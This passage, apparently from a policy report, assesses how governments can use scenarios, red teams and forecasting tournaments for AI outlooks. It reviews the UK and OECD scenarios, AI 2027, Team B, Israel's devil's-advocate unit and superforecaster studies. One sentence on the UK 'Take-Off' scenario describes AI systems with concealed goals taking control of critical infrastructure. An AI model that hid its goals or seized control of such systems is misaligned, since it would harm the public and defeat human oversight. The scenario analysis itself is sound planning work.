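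Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 100% doesn't undo the damage. Suppose an analyst gives three outcomes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, then raises the last two to 45% and 25% after a workshop. The total is now 130%. Dividing each probability by 1.3 gives 46%, 35% and 19%, so the most likely outcome has dropped 14 points even though the analyst learned nothing new about the world.

Scenarios can also reduce overconfidence. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Paul Schoemaker (1993) reports experiments in which business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after considering scenarios. The ranges widened only when the scenarios were believable, and very extreme scenarios could narrow them. This is a problem for anyone writing about transformative AI, because many officials will find an accurate description of it extreme.

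Phadnis and colleagues (2015) came closer to real decisions in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, which studied practitioners judging long-term transport investments. Using several scenarios did not raise or lower the experts' confidence overall. But they changed their minds about particular investments depending on how well each would do in the scenario they had just used, and they moved towards more flexible options. Scenario planners hope for that flexibility, but if one scenario can change an expert's view of an investment, whoever chooses the scenarios has a lot of influence over the result.

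All these experiments measured judgments. No study seems to have assigned some ministries to use scenarios and others not to, then compared how they coped. The best-known evidence from a real organisation is Wack's account of Shell, where he ran the exercise himself. Even he estimated that no more than a third of the company's main decision centres were acting on the scenarios before the crisis.

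The American record is similar. In *How the US does foresight*, Burrows (2021) writes that scenarios became more elaborate and spread through many agencies, but that the government never fully built foresight into its decisions. He was the principal author of three editions of *Global Trends*, so he had no reason to play down its influence. He considers the military the best customer for such work, partly because it has to justify spending on weapons it may not need for decades. An agency can therefore use scenarios heavily without revising any of its views.

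### The UK scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises UK ministers, wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. Its staff chose five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations. They discarded the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, rather than the most likely.

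GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five new narratives and treats the displacement of workers as a separate, sixth uncertainty. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 and AI adds little to growth. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and systems with concealed goals gain control over critical infrastructure. The five narratives cover very different futures, unlike the single pandemic case that UK planners used before Covid-19. They leave out UK government action so that departments can test their own policies against them.

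GO-Science staff excluded estimates of likelihood from the work, but their key findings contain forecasts. For example, they expect a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, whereas in the "Open Frontier" scenario many companies and countries compete at that level. They must consider this part of the scenario less likely than continued dominance by a few, but a reader can't tell whether they would give it 40% or 4%.

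Each narrative scores the six uncertainties from 1 to 5 and describes the world in 2030. Departments have to work out for themselves what to look for in 2027, though some narratives contain dated events they could use, such as a fall in AI share prices in 2028.

GO-Science published the scenarios only in June 2026, so it is too early to say which is closest. "Slow Burn" already looks doubtful in one respect. It describes AI as still limited at producing novel insights in 2030, but by the autumn of 2026 AI was solving major open problems in mathematics. The scenario does allow AI to outperform experts in fields where computers can check the answers, and mathematics may be one of them.

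### The OECD scenarios

In February 2026, the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper with clearer indicators. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence up to October 2025 and interviewed nine experts. They wrote four scenarios and scored AI on nine abilities in each. They also estimated AI's time horizon on software tasks in mid-2030, at a 50% success rate.

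| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Mid-2030 | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Stops at twice the 2025 level | 4 hours | 0.1 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 1.2 |
| Progress continues | Doubles every 7 months | 24 days | 14 |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Over 18 |

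The last column is a conversion. Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, so their days seem to be 24 hours long. "24 days" would then mean 576 hours of work, and an official who read it as 24 eight-hour working days would underestimate the work by a factor of three.

The figure for stalled progress was out of date before the paper appeared. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about five hours, and METR had already published its measurement of that model in December 2025. Its successor reached about 12 hours in February, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. That put them, three and a half years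 early, close to the 48 hours that Hobbs and colleagues gave for slowing progress. If that pace continued, AI would pass 576 hours around the start of 2028.

These comparisons are rough. METR has changed its set of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities are getting harder to measure. The idea of a stall has held up better than the number, because AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau, as Hobbs and colleagues point out.

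It is also unclear how well the indicator reflects ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and that the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such figures with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the task lengths estimated from METR's measure were 33 times those of the tasks AI completed inside OpenAI, and 41 times those inside Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, so practice may be falling further behind the tests. An outlook that uses task length to forecast employment should probably track it both in tests and in the workplace.

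The fastest OECD scenario depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the last, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. If the first doubling takes 7 months, infinitely many doublings take 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months, so the formula gives an infinite task length in under six years. With 30% less time per doubling, this happens after 23 months. Hobbs and colleagues report that using 30% would bring the scenario forward to 2027, while using 3% would delay it to 2034.

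Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios because they consider the evidence too weak to rule any of them out. But a scenario can be very unlikely without being ruled out, and the experts they interviewed mostly expected AI in 2030 to fall between the "slows" and "continues" cases. They could have asked all nine experts for probabilities and published the range.

### *AI 2027*

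Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They used trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people to write a single story with two endings. Because they put dates and numbers in it, anyone can check how closely events match it.

AI 2027 gives its story as a whole no probability, and its title is easily mistaken for its authors' forecast. In the story, AI fully automates coding in 2027, but in early 2026 two of the authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, expected this around 2029 or in the early 2030s. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked with their models, had expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. It reports that the authors moved towards its view during 2025 and back again in early 2026. The scenario's text stayed the same throughout, so someone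 who read only the story would have missed these changes.

Lifland and Kokotajlo list revenue, company valuations, coding time horizons and the speed-up of AI research as the indicators to watch in 2026. They check whether events run faster or slower than the scenario and adjust their forecast accordingly. They estimate that 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, but the results varied widely between predictions. The best score on a standard coding test was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. The leading developer was at most two months ahead of its rivals, instead of the predicted three to nine. Coding time horizons grew as fast as the model behind the scenario predicted, but at only 66% of the pace shown on the published graph, because the graph contained an error.

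The grade also depends on how the grader counts. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions raises the pace to 75%, and taking their median raises it to 84%, largely because seven of them concern computing power. *AI 2027 Tracker*, a tally on the forum LessWrong, rates 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. Without the 22 marked "emerging" or "not yet testable", the share is 27 of 31, or 87%.

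### Giving each scenario a weight

None of these exercises gives a finance ministry a number for its forecast. The IMF's AI scenarios and the Anthropic Institute's also come without probabilities. So officials usually discuss a dramatic scenario at a workshop, give it no weight, and plan next year's budget on the same growth rate as before.

GO-Science staff would object that calculating probabilities can't resolve uncertainty this deep. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding instead of debating precise probabilities. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This is a good argument for writing contingency plans, most of which cost little, but it doesn't help a treasury, which has to put some growth rate in its budget. A baseline that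 ignores a scenario in practice gives it a probability of zero, which is harder to defend than a rough guess.

Analysts can't attach percentages to the UK scenarios as written, because GO-Science describes them as overlapping and expects the real future to contain elements of each. They first need to define outcomes that exclude one another. The example below does this for AI's effect on annual productivity growth, using invented weights.

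| Case | Weight | Effect on growth (points) | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain | 80% | +0.1 | 0.080 |
| Boom | 15% | +1.5 | 0.225 |
| Loss | 5% | −0.5 | −0.025 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.280 |

The expected gain is 0.28 points, nearly three times the gain in the most likely case. The boom accounts for four-fifths of it. If analysts moved another 15 percentage points of probability from the small gain to the boom, the expected gain would rise to 0.49 points. The expected gain therefore depends mostly on the probability of the boom, which is also the hardest to estimate.

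The spread matters more than the average, because none of the three cases produces the average gain of 0.28 points. Each extra tenth of a point of growth adds very roughly $0.4 trillion to US federal revenue over ten years. If the Treasury raised its assumption from 0.1 to 0.28 points, it would expect about $0.7 trillion more, with an 85% chance of falling short. Revenue would be about $5.6 trillion above the old assumption in a boom and about $2.4 trillion below it in the loss case.

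The problem is clearer with jobs. Suppose the boom displaces 2 million workers and the other cases displace none, so the weighted average is 300,000. A labour ministry that paid for 300,000 training places would have an 85% chance of needing none of them and a 15% chance of being 1.7 million short. It would do better with a small programme and a plan to expand it quickly.

### Tying scenarios to forecastable questions

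The weight given to a scenario is only as good as the evidence behind it, and nobody can score a forecast about 2036 for ten years. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. Planners write the scenarios, then look for nearer events that would be more likely in one scenario than in another. Forecasters estimate the probability of each event, and their estimates show which scenario is becoming more likely.

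For example, suppose analysts ask whether people will use AI for more than 8% of US work by the end of 2027, and they put the chance at 60% if a boom is coming and 10% in each of the other two cases. (These figures are also invented.) With the weights in the table, the overall chance is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 17.5%.

If it happens, the weight of the boom rises from 15% to 0.09 ÷ 0.175, or 51%, and the expected gain rises from 0.28 to 0.80 points. If it doesn't, the weight falls to 7% and the expected gain to 0.17 points. The analysts worked out these changes in advance, so they have less room to explain the result away.

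The question is useful even before anyone knows the answer. If skilled forecasters gave it a 40% chance, their forecast would conflict with the analysts' figures. To match it while keeping the 60% and 10%, the analysts would have to change the boom's weight to 60%. Otherwise, they would have to explain why they disagree with the forecasters.

To help show which scenario is unfolding, a question must have different answers in different scenarios. GDP growth in 2027 is a poor choice because it barely differs between the Anthropic Institute's scenarios until later years. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking whether AI can complete several-week software projects without help, which would distinguish the slower OECD scenarios from the faster ones years before 2030.

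Cotra forecast something similar in January 2026. Her median for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be above about 40 hours. By November it was around 40. That is a reason to give more weight to the scenarios in which AI improves quickly, although a single result near the top of her range doesn't show that she is badly calibrated.

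## Using red teams to challenge an outlook

Analysts who write scenarios together may share a mistaken assumption that none of them notices. A red team is a group assigned to challenge an assessment. (At AI companies, red teams instead attack a model to find its weaknesses.) Inquiries into past failures often recommend red teams, but the evidence that they work is mixed. Of the two best-known red teams, one overestimated a threat that officials were already overestimating, and the other gave warnings that had no effect.

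### Ways to organise a challenge

The easiest method is to appoint a devil's advocate, who must argue against the draft whatever they believe. The advocate finds the assumption that matters most to the conclusion, builds the best case against it from the draft's own evidence, and presents that case before managers approve the draft.

A rival team gets the same evidence as the drafters but writes its own assessment. The two teams then compare their conclusions, and whoever commissioned the exercise decides what to change. This is expensive because the institution pays for the analysis twice.

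Outside reviewers don't write an assessment. They read the draft and the documents behind it, interview the drafters and recommend changes.

Analysts can also follow a structured technique, a fixed procedure for questioning their own reasoning. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) focuses mostly on techniques that people can use in their daily work, because formal red teams take time and staff that offices often lack. But analysts who check their own work bring the same assumptions to the check.

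### The CIA's Team B

In the 1970s a presidential advisory board wanted outsiders to write a rival to the official US estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The board had a reasonable case, since US intelligence had underestimated the Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s. CIA director William Colby refused in 1975. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976, when President Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his party, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). One rival team studied low-altitude air defence and another studied missile accuracy. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is what people usually mean by "Team B".

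Some of Team B's criticisms of method were fair. They included objections to rivalry between agencies and to the habit of studying each Soviet weapons programme in isolation, according to the sympathetic introduction in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025).

Team B's own estimates were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets deployed only 235, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Team B also claimed that Soviet engineers were working on a submarine that sonar could not detect. It found no evidence of one but suggested that the lack of detections might mean the submarine was already at sea, an argument that no observation could have counted against.

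In 1989 a CIA review found that the agency had substantially overestimated the Soviet threat every year from 1974 to 1986. So the official estimate was already too high when Team B attacked it for being too low. A rival team that doubted the threat might have improved the estimate.

The main fault was how officials chose the members. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* criticised the team's mix of political views, though three senators added views of their own. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'* goes further and treats the whole concept as the real problem in US intelligence. That seems too strong, because the exercise mostly shows what happens when everyone on the rival team leans the same way. Anyone who commissions such a team should ask whether they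 would have picked the same people if they had expected those people to find a smaller threat.

### Israel's devil's-advocate unit

Israeli military intelligence created a permanent devil's-advocate unit in 1974, after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack the year before. Its job is to check and contradict the assessments of other branches, according to Al Majalla. It is nicknamed "Ipcha Mistabra", Aramaic for roughly "the opposite turned out to be true". By 2023 the unit had only a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures*. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, adds that the army had lowered the rank of the unit's commander.

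In the three weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, the head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit warned four times that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which cites Israel's Channel 12. Two of the warnings were written assessments sent in late September to all senior decision-makers in the army and the government. They challenged the prevailing view that Israel had deterred Hamas. Leaders kept that view, and the attackers killed about 1,200 people.

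The warnings look better in hindsight than they were, because a "confrontation" could have meant rocket fire. The Jerusalem Post reports that the army's own investigations concluded that the main failure was never considering that Hamas might try a mass invasion. Intelligence officers had not noticed three occasions in 2022 and 2023 when Hamas came close to launching one.

A sergeant outside the unit, known as "V", came closer to anticipating the attack. Shortly before it happened, she warned senior officers by email that Hamas's plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel had responded to her warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me", according to the Institute for Defense Analyses.

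*Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that most explanations of the surprise neglect political leaders, whose worldviews and priorities help determine whether they challenge, discount or ignore a warning. If so, a larger unit might not have helped much.

A unit whose job is to disagree also has trouble getting attention when it is right. As an invented example, suppose there is a 2% chance of an attack in any month, and the unit warns in 30% of quiet months and 60% of months with an attack. After a warning, the chance of an attack is still only about 4%. If an analyst with no duty to disagree warns in 5% of quiet months and 50% of months with an attack, the chance after her warning is about 17%. Leaders therefore have some reason to discount a devil's advocate. But even a rise from 2% to 4% could justify a cheap precaution, such as sending more soldiers to the border for a few weeks.

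### Assigned and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a devil's advocate has the same effect as someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the design of one experiment, in which participants decided on compensation in a legal case. Each participant read arguments that seemed to come from other people but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some groups, a third argued for a high amount, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases.

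When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with further support for their original view. In a second experiment, published in 2001, Nemeth and her colleagues counted and rated the solutions people proposed. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who really held the assigned opinion, one who really disagreed with it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter improved the group's thinking more than any of the devil's advocates did.

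In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't properly argue with someone who is only pretending. She adds that even a dissenter who is wrong can help by breaking the majority's unanimity.

So an institution should probably look for people who already disagree with its draft before asking a colleague to pretend to disagree. But the experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not forecast accuracy. Team B's members and V were presumably sincere.

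### Testing analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is among the best-known structured techniques in intelligence work. It has eight steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Put both in a table, and rate how consistent each item of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to +2.
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
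5. Add up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few items.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. List future signs that would support or undermine them.

The scoring in step 5 can give odd results. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five items of evidence. One hypothesis is rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another is rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks the second as more likely because it ignores the strong support for the first.

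ACH also has no step for considering base rates. Dhami (2019) points out that it can depart from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others. This is normally the case with discontinuities. If the chance of a pandemic next year is 3%, a method that starts by treating "pandemic" and "no pandemic" alike will probably mislead.

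Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 UK intelligence analysts either to use ACH, just after training in it, or to use any approach they liked. The analysts had to estimate how likely a detained man was to belong to each of four fictional tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was in it, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities.

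| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between analysts' ratings of the evidence and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

ACH helped analysts see which evidence was useful, but it didn't improve their probability estimates. The difference in average error between the two groups could be due to chance. The analysts were also fairly new, with 14 months' experience on average, and neither group's answers distinguished well between the tribes, which made any benefit of ACH harder to detect.

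Simple arithmetic worked better. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to sum to 100%, the average error fell by 35%. Also averaging the answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%, and most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people. Some of that benefit came from smoothing out extreme answers, since averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the four tribes, which it couldn't do for random numbers.

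Another experiment tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught UK intelligence analysts, using a case adapted from US intelligence on Iraqi weapons. ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The experiment had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so this is weak evidence that ACH does nothing. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) found that ACH reduced the bias only in people with no experience of analysis.

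The researchers supplied the hypotheses in the tribe experiment, so the experiment did not test whether ACH helps analysts think of an event that nobody has named. Listing outcomes and signs to watch for takes little effort and may well be worthwhile, but the evidence doesn't support using ACH scores to set probabilities.

### Red teams in the UK since Covid-19

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which found groupthink in pandemic planning, recommended that all four UK governments use red teams to challenge the evidence, policies and advice behind their planning for the largest emergencies. It wanted team members from outside government and the civil service, according to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026). In January 2025, UK ministers agreed that red teams were effective but did not commit to using outsiders, Civil Service World reported.

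The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) promised a red-teaming pilot in autumn 2025 and a wider service, led by GO-Science, by autumn 2026. Departments could use the service case by case. That leaves the choice with the people whose plans need challenging, and the most confident departments may be the least likely to use it.

*The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports that by July 2026 a dedicated red team, supported by GO-Science, had challenged the government's assessment of all 23 of its emergency response capabilities. The assessment had never included a red team before. But the assessment measures readiness against the government's own reasonable worst-case scenarios. A red team with the same task in 2019 could have found every gap in the influenza plans without asking whether influenza was the right disease to plan for.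 The Cabinet Office has separate expert groups that review the risks themselves.

It also intends to set up independent panels, chaired by people from outside government, to examine plans for each of the largest risks. Ministers have promised to publish each panel's conclusions with an account of how officials responded, except where secrecy prevents it. The panels were due to begin work in April 2026, after a pilot in December 2025, but in July the Cabinet Office said the full programme had not yet launched. Scottish officials reported in January 2026 that they were still developing their red-team capacity with the UK government.

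### What a useful red team needs

A red team needs the same evidence the drafters have. For a budget forecast, that includes the model and its inputs, because people who see only the published text can't test the model for hidden limits.

Red team members should not depend on the drafters or the drafters' managers for promotion. They should also disagree with one another, because a team chosen for one opinion can only push the outlook in one direction.

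Before 2008, reviewers at the IMF usually saw drafts too late to change the message. A red team should therefore meet the drafters when they choose their assumptions, and again once they have a full draft but still have time to rewrite it.

Someone senior should have to answer each challenge in writing by a fixed date. They could accept the challenge, reject it with a reason, or name the evidence that would settle it. Israeli leaders received two written assessments from their devil's advocate, and this rule would have made them explain why they still thought Hamas was deterred. Their explanation might have been poor, but an investigator could at least have found it afterwards. The red team should also attach probabilities to its warnings, so that its false alarms are counted too.

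### Challenges for an AI outlook

Each question below has to be answered with a number or a change to the text. That makes the questions harder to avoid than general advice to "consider AI more," which is easy to accept and then ignore.

- **How much work will people do with AI in the final year?** CBO's boost of 0.1 points a year adds about 1% to productivity over ten years. In the Anthropic Institute's formula, with a gain of 35% on each task, people would need to use AI for only about 6% of work to produce that. With a gain of 10%, it would be about 18%. Recent estimates of current use range from 1.4% to 5.7%, so the drafters should say which combination they expect and why.
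- **What would change if AI stopped improving tomorrow?** If no number in the outlook would change, the drafters have in effect already assumed that it will.
- **How old is the evidence on AI's abilities?** The length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. If an outlook stays in use for 14 months after its data cut-off, that length will have grown about 15-fold at the same pace.
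- **Who pays for the data centres?** An outlook with high AI investment and almost no productivity gain needs to explain where the investors' returns come from, or include some chance of a bust.
- **What is the chance that AI adds more than 1 point to annual growth, and what is the chance that it adds nothing?** Asking for both gives sceptics and enthusiasts something to challenge.
- **Which AI emergency is missing?** A red team could name one, such as a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down hospitals, and ask which department would respond.

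### Challengers who work for AI developers

Many of the people best able to answer these questions work for AI companies. They know about unreleased models and can see how their colleagues use them, while economists in a finance ministry mostly can't. But their employers have a financial interest in bold forecasts, and may also benefit if officials think the dangers are under control. A red team made up of company staff could repeat Team B's mistake. But leaving them out is risky too, because outside forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's abilities.

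The best compromise is probably to use company staff as witnesses rather than members of the red team. They would give evidence and answer questions, but other people would write the challenges and judge the replies. The red team should ask for measurements more than opinions, for example the length of the tasks that AI completes inside the company and how that has changed over the past year. It should put the same questions to several companies separately, and give extra weight to evidence that goes against a company's interests, such as an admission that its own staff get little benefit from AI.

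Independent evaluators can check some of what companies report, but they depend on the companies for access and can't always publish what they see, as with METR's work at Anthropic. A government could ask for a few red-team members to read the unpublished evidence in confidence, then publish only their conclusion.

Former employees can speak more freely, though some still own shares or have signed confidentiality agreements. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly. At the recent pace, someone who left a year ago has missed about a tenfold increase in the length of the tasks AI can complete. All members should disclose their financial interests in AI, and the chair should have none.

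## Running forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

A red team can object that an outlook gives a risk too little weight, but someone still has to estimate the right weight. Forecasting tournaments do this by asking many people for probabilities on well-defined questions and scoring their forecasts once the outcomes are known. Tournaments have produced good evidence that people can learn to forecast better, but most of it concerns fairly common events within the next year, so it applies only partly to discontinuities.

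### How a tournament works

Organisers start by writing questions that leave no room to argue about the answer. A common check is whether a clairvoyant could answer without asking what the question means. "Will AI cause mass unemployment?" fails this check. "Will the official US unemployment rate for December 2028 be above 6%?" passes, although it leaves out whether AI was the cause.

Forecasters then give probabilities and can usually revise them as news arrives. In a prediction market, they instead trade contracts that each pay, say, $1 if the event happens. A price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%, and someone who believes the chance is 40% can expect to make 10 cents on each contract they buy.

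The organisers combine the answers, often giving more weight to people with good records. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) describes a weighted average of the logarithms of the odds. The combined forecast tends to be too cautious, because each person has only part of the evidence. If ten people have found ten different reasons to say 70%, together they have grounds for a higher figure. Organisers therefore often move the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. One way is to square the odds, which turns a 70% forecast (odds of 2.33) into 84% (odds of 5.44).

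Sharpening can do harm when the event is rare. Squaring the odds would have turned the UK's estimate of a 3% chance of an influenza pandemic in any year into 0.1%. If the forecasters all took their 3% from the same historical base rate, they had no separate evidence to justify the change. Sharpening is safer when it moves a forecast away from the base rate rather than away from 50%.

Most tournaments use the Brier score, where lower is better, averaged over questions and often over every day a question is open. Daily averaging rewards people who get close early. The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance can expect to score 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%.

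Even so, *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) points out that the winner of a big contest is often not one of its best forecasters. A large field contains many slightly worse forecasters, and a few of them will be lucky enough to outscore the best. Organisers need a second season to find out who is skilled.

### The tournament of 2011 to 2015

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored the best-known forecasting tournament. Five university-based teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. The project began its first year with 2,246 volunteers, who needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the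 first two years and 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. In the first year, some volunteers instead learned to imagine different scenarios. Both kinds of training improved accuracy, but the scenario training improved it less.

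The table shows average Brier scores in the second year for questions open at least a month. The scores are half those Mellers and colleagues published, to fit the scale from 0 to 1. On a yes-or-no question, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
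| In teams, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks of a question, training alone cut the error by 8%, teamwork alone by 18% and the two together by 28%. The project placed the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, called superforecasters, in five elite teams of 12. They were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last.

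*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) found that the superforecasters' scores did not fall back over the next two years, as we would expect if they had merely been lucky in the first. But the project put all 60 of them into elite teams, so the experiment can't separate their talent from the benefit of working with one another. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that accurate forecasters tended to be intelligent, open-minded and well informed about politics.

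### Did outsiders beat analysts with secret information?

The project became famous for the claim that its amateurs beat professional analysts who could read classified reports. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the project's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of several rivals, including a prediction market in which intelligence analysts traded.

The project's winning forecast beat the analysts' market by about 30%. It used the project's best statistical method to combine forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and several dozen superforecasters, so the gap doesn't measure superforecasters alone against analysts. The analysts' forecast was a market price, and when the project ran its own market, that market did only slightly better than the analysts' market. Much of the 30% may therefore come from the method of combining forecasts, which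 the agencies could have copied.

In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Leech and Yagudin (2022) reviewed the wider evidence and found strong support for the claim that top forecasters beat the public and simple models, but surprisingly little for the claim that they beat experts.

It isn't clear that the analysts' market beat ordinary intelligence reports either. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and posted the same questions on the market. The reports gave likelihoods in words, so five experienced analysts estimated the probability each passage implied. The market was more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputes this result because the five analysts had stated their own forecasts first, so their estimates of the reports' probabilities could partly reflect their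 own opinions.

An agency can benefit from training without settling this argument. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, but the problem looked correctable. The Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied were underconfident. They may have done better because they gave numerical probabilities as part of their job.

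### Forecasts over decades

Few old forecasts can be used to test accuracy over ten years or more, because most are too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses a rare set that can be scored. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that borders would change or regions would secede.

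In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), specialists on nuclear proliferation were good at telling which countries would become nuclear powers. In a pair where only one country did, they gave that country the higher probability about 98% of the time at 5 years and 97% at 25, where guessing would give 50%. For other forecasters, the figure fell from 93% to 89%. For border changes, it fell from 86% to 75%, and specialists did no better than other forecasters.

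The specialists gave North Korea a 72% chance over 25 years and Pakistan 71%, while the others gave each little more than 50%. The specialists also gave 52% to Iran, which had made no such declaration by 2022.

This is real evidence of skill over decades, but there isn't much of it. The 1988 group had 13 people, four of them specialists, and the 1997 group had 34. They spent about a minute on each country. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they admit that the questions were easy and the period was calm.

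The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that the two subjects differed because a country needs a fairly short list of things to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many local reasons. By that reasoning, AI's abilities, which depend heavily on chips and money, might be easier to forecast far ahead than its effects on jobs or politics. But this is only a guess, since superforecasters badly underestimated AI's abilities in the 2022 tournament.

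The forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods. If the risk of an event is 10% in every five-year period, it is 41% over 25 years. Anyone who commissions long-range forecasts should ask for estimates over several periods and check that they are consistent.

In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave, on average, a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73 (averaging the 10- and 25-year forecasts; lower is better).

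### Why scores say little about rare events

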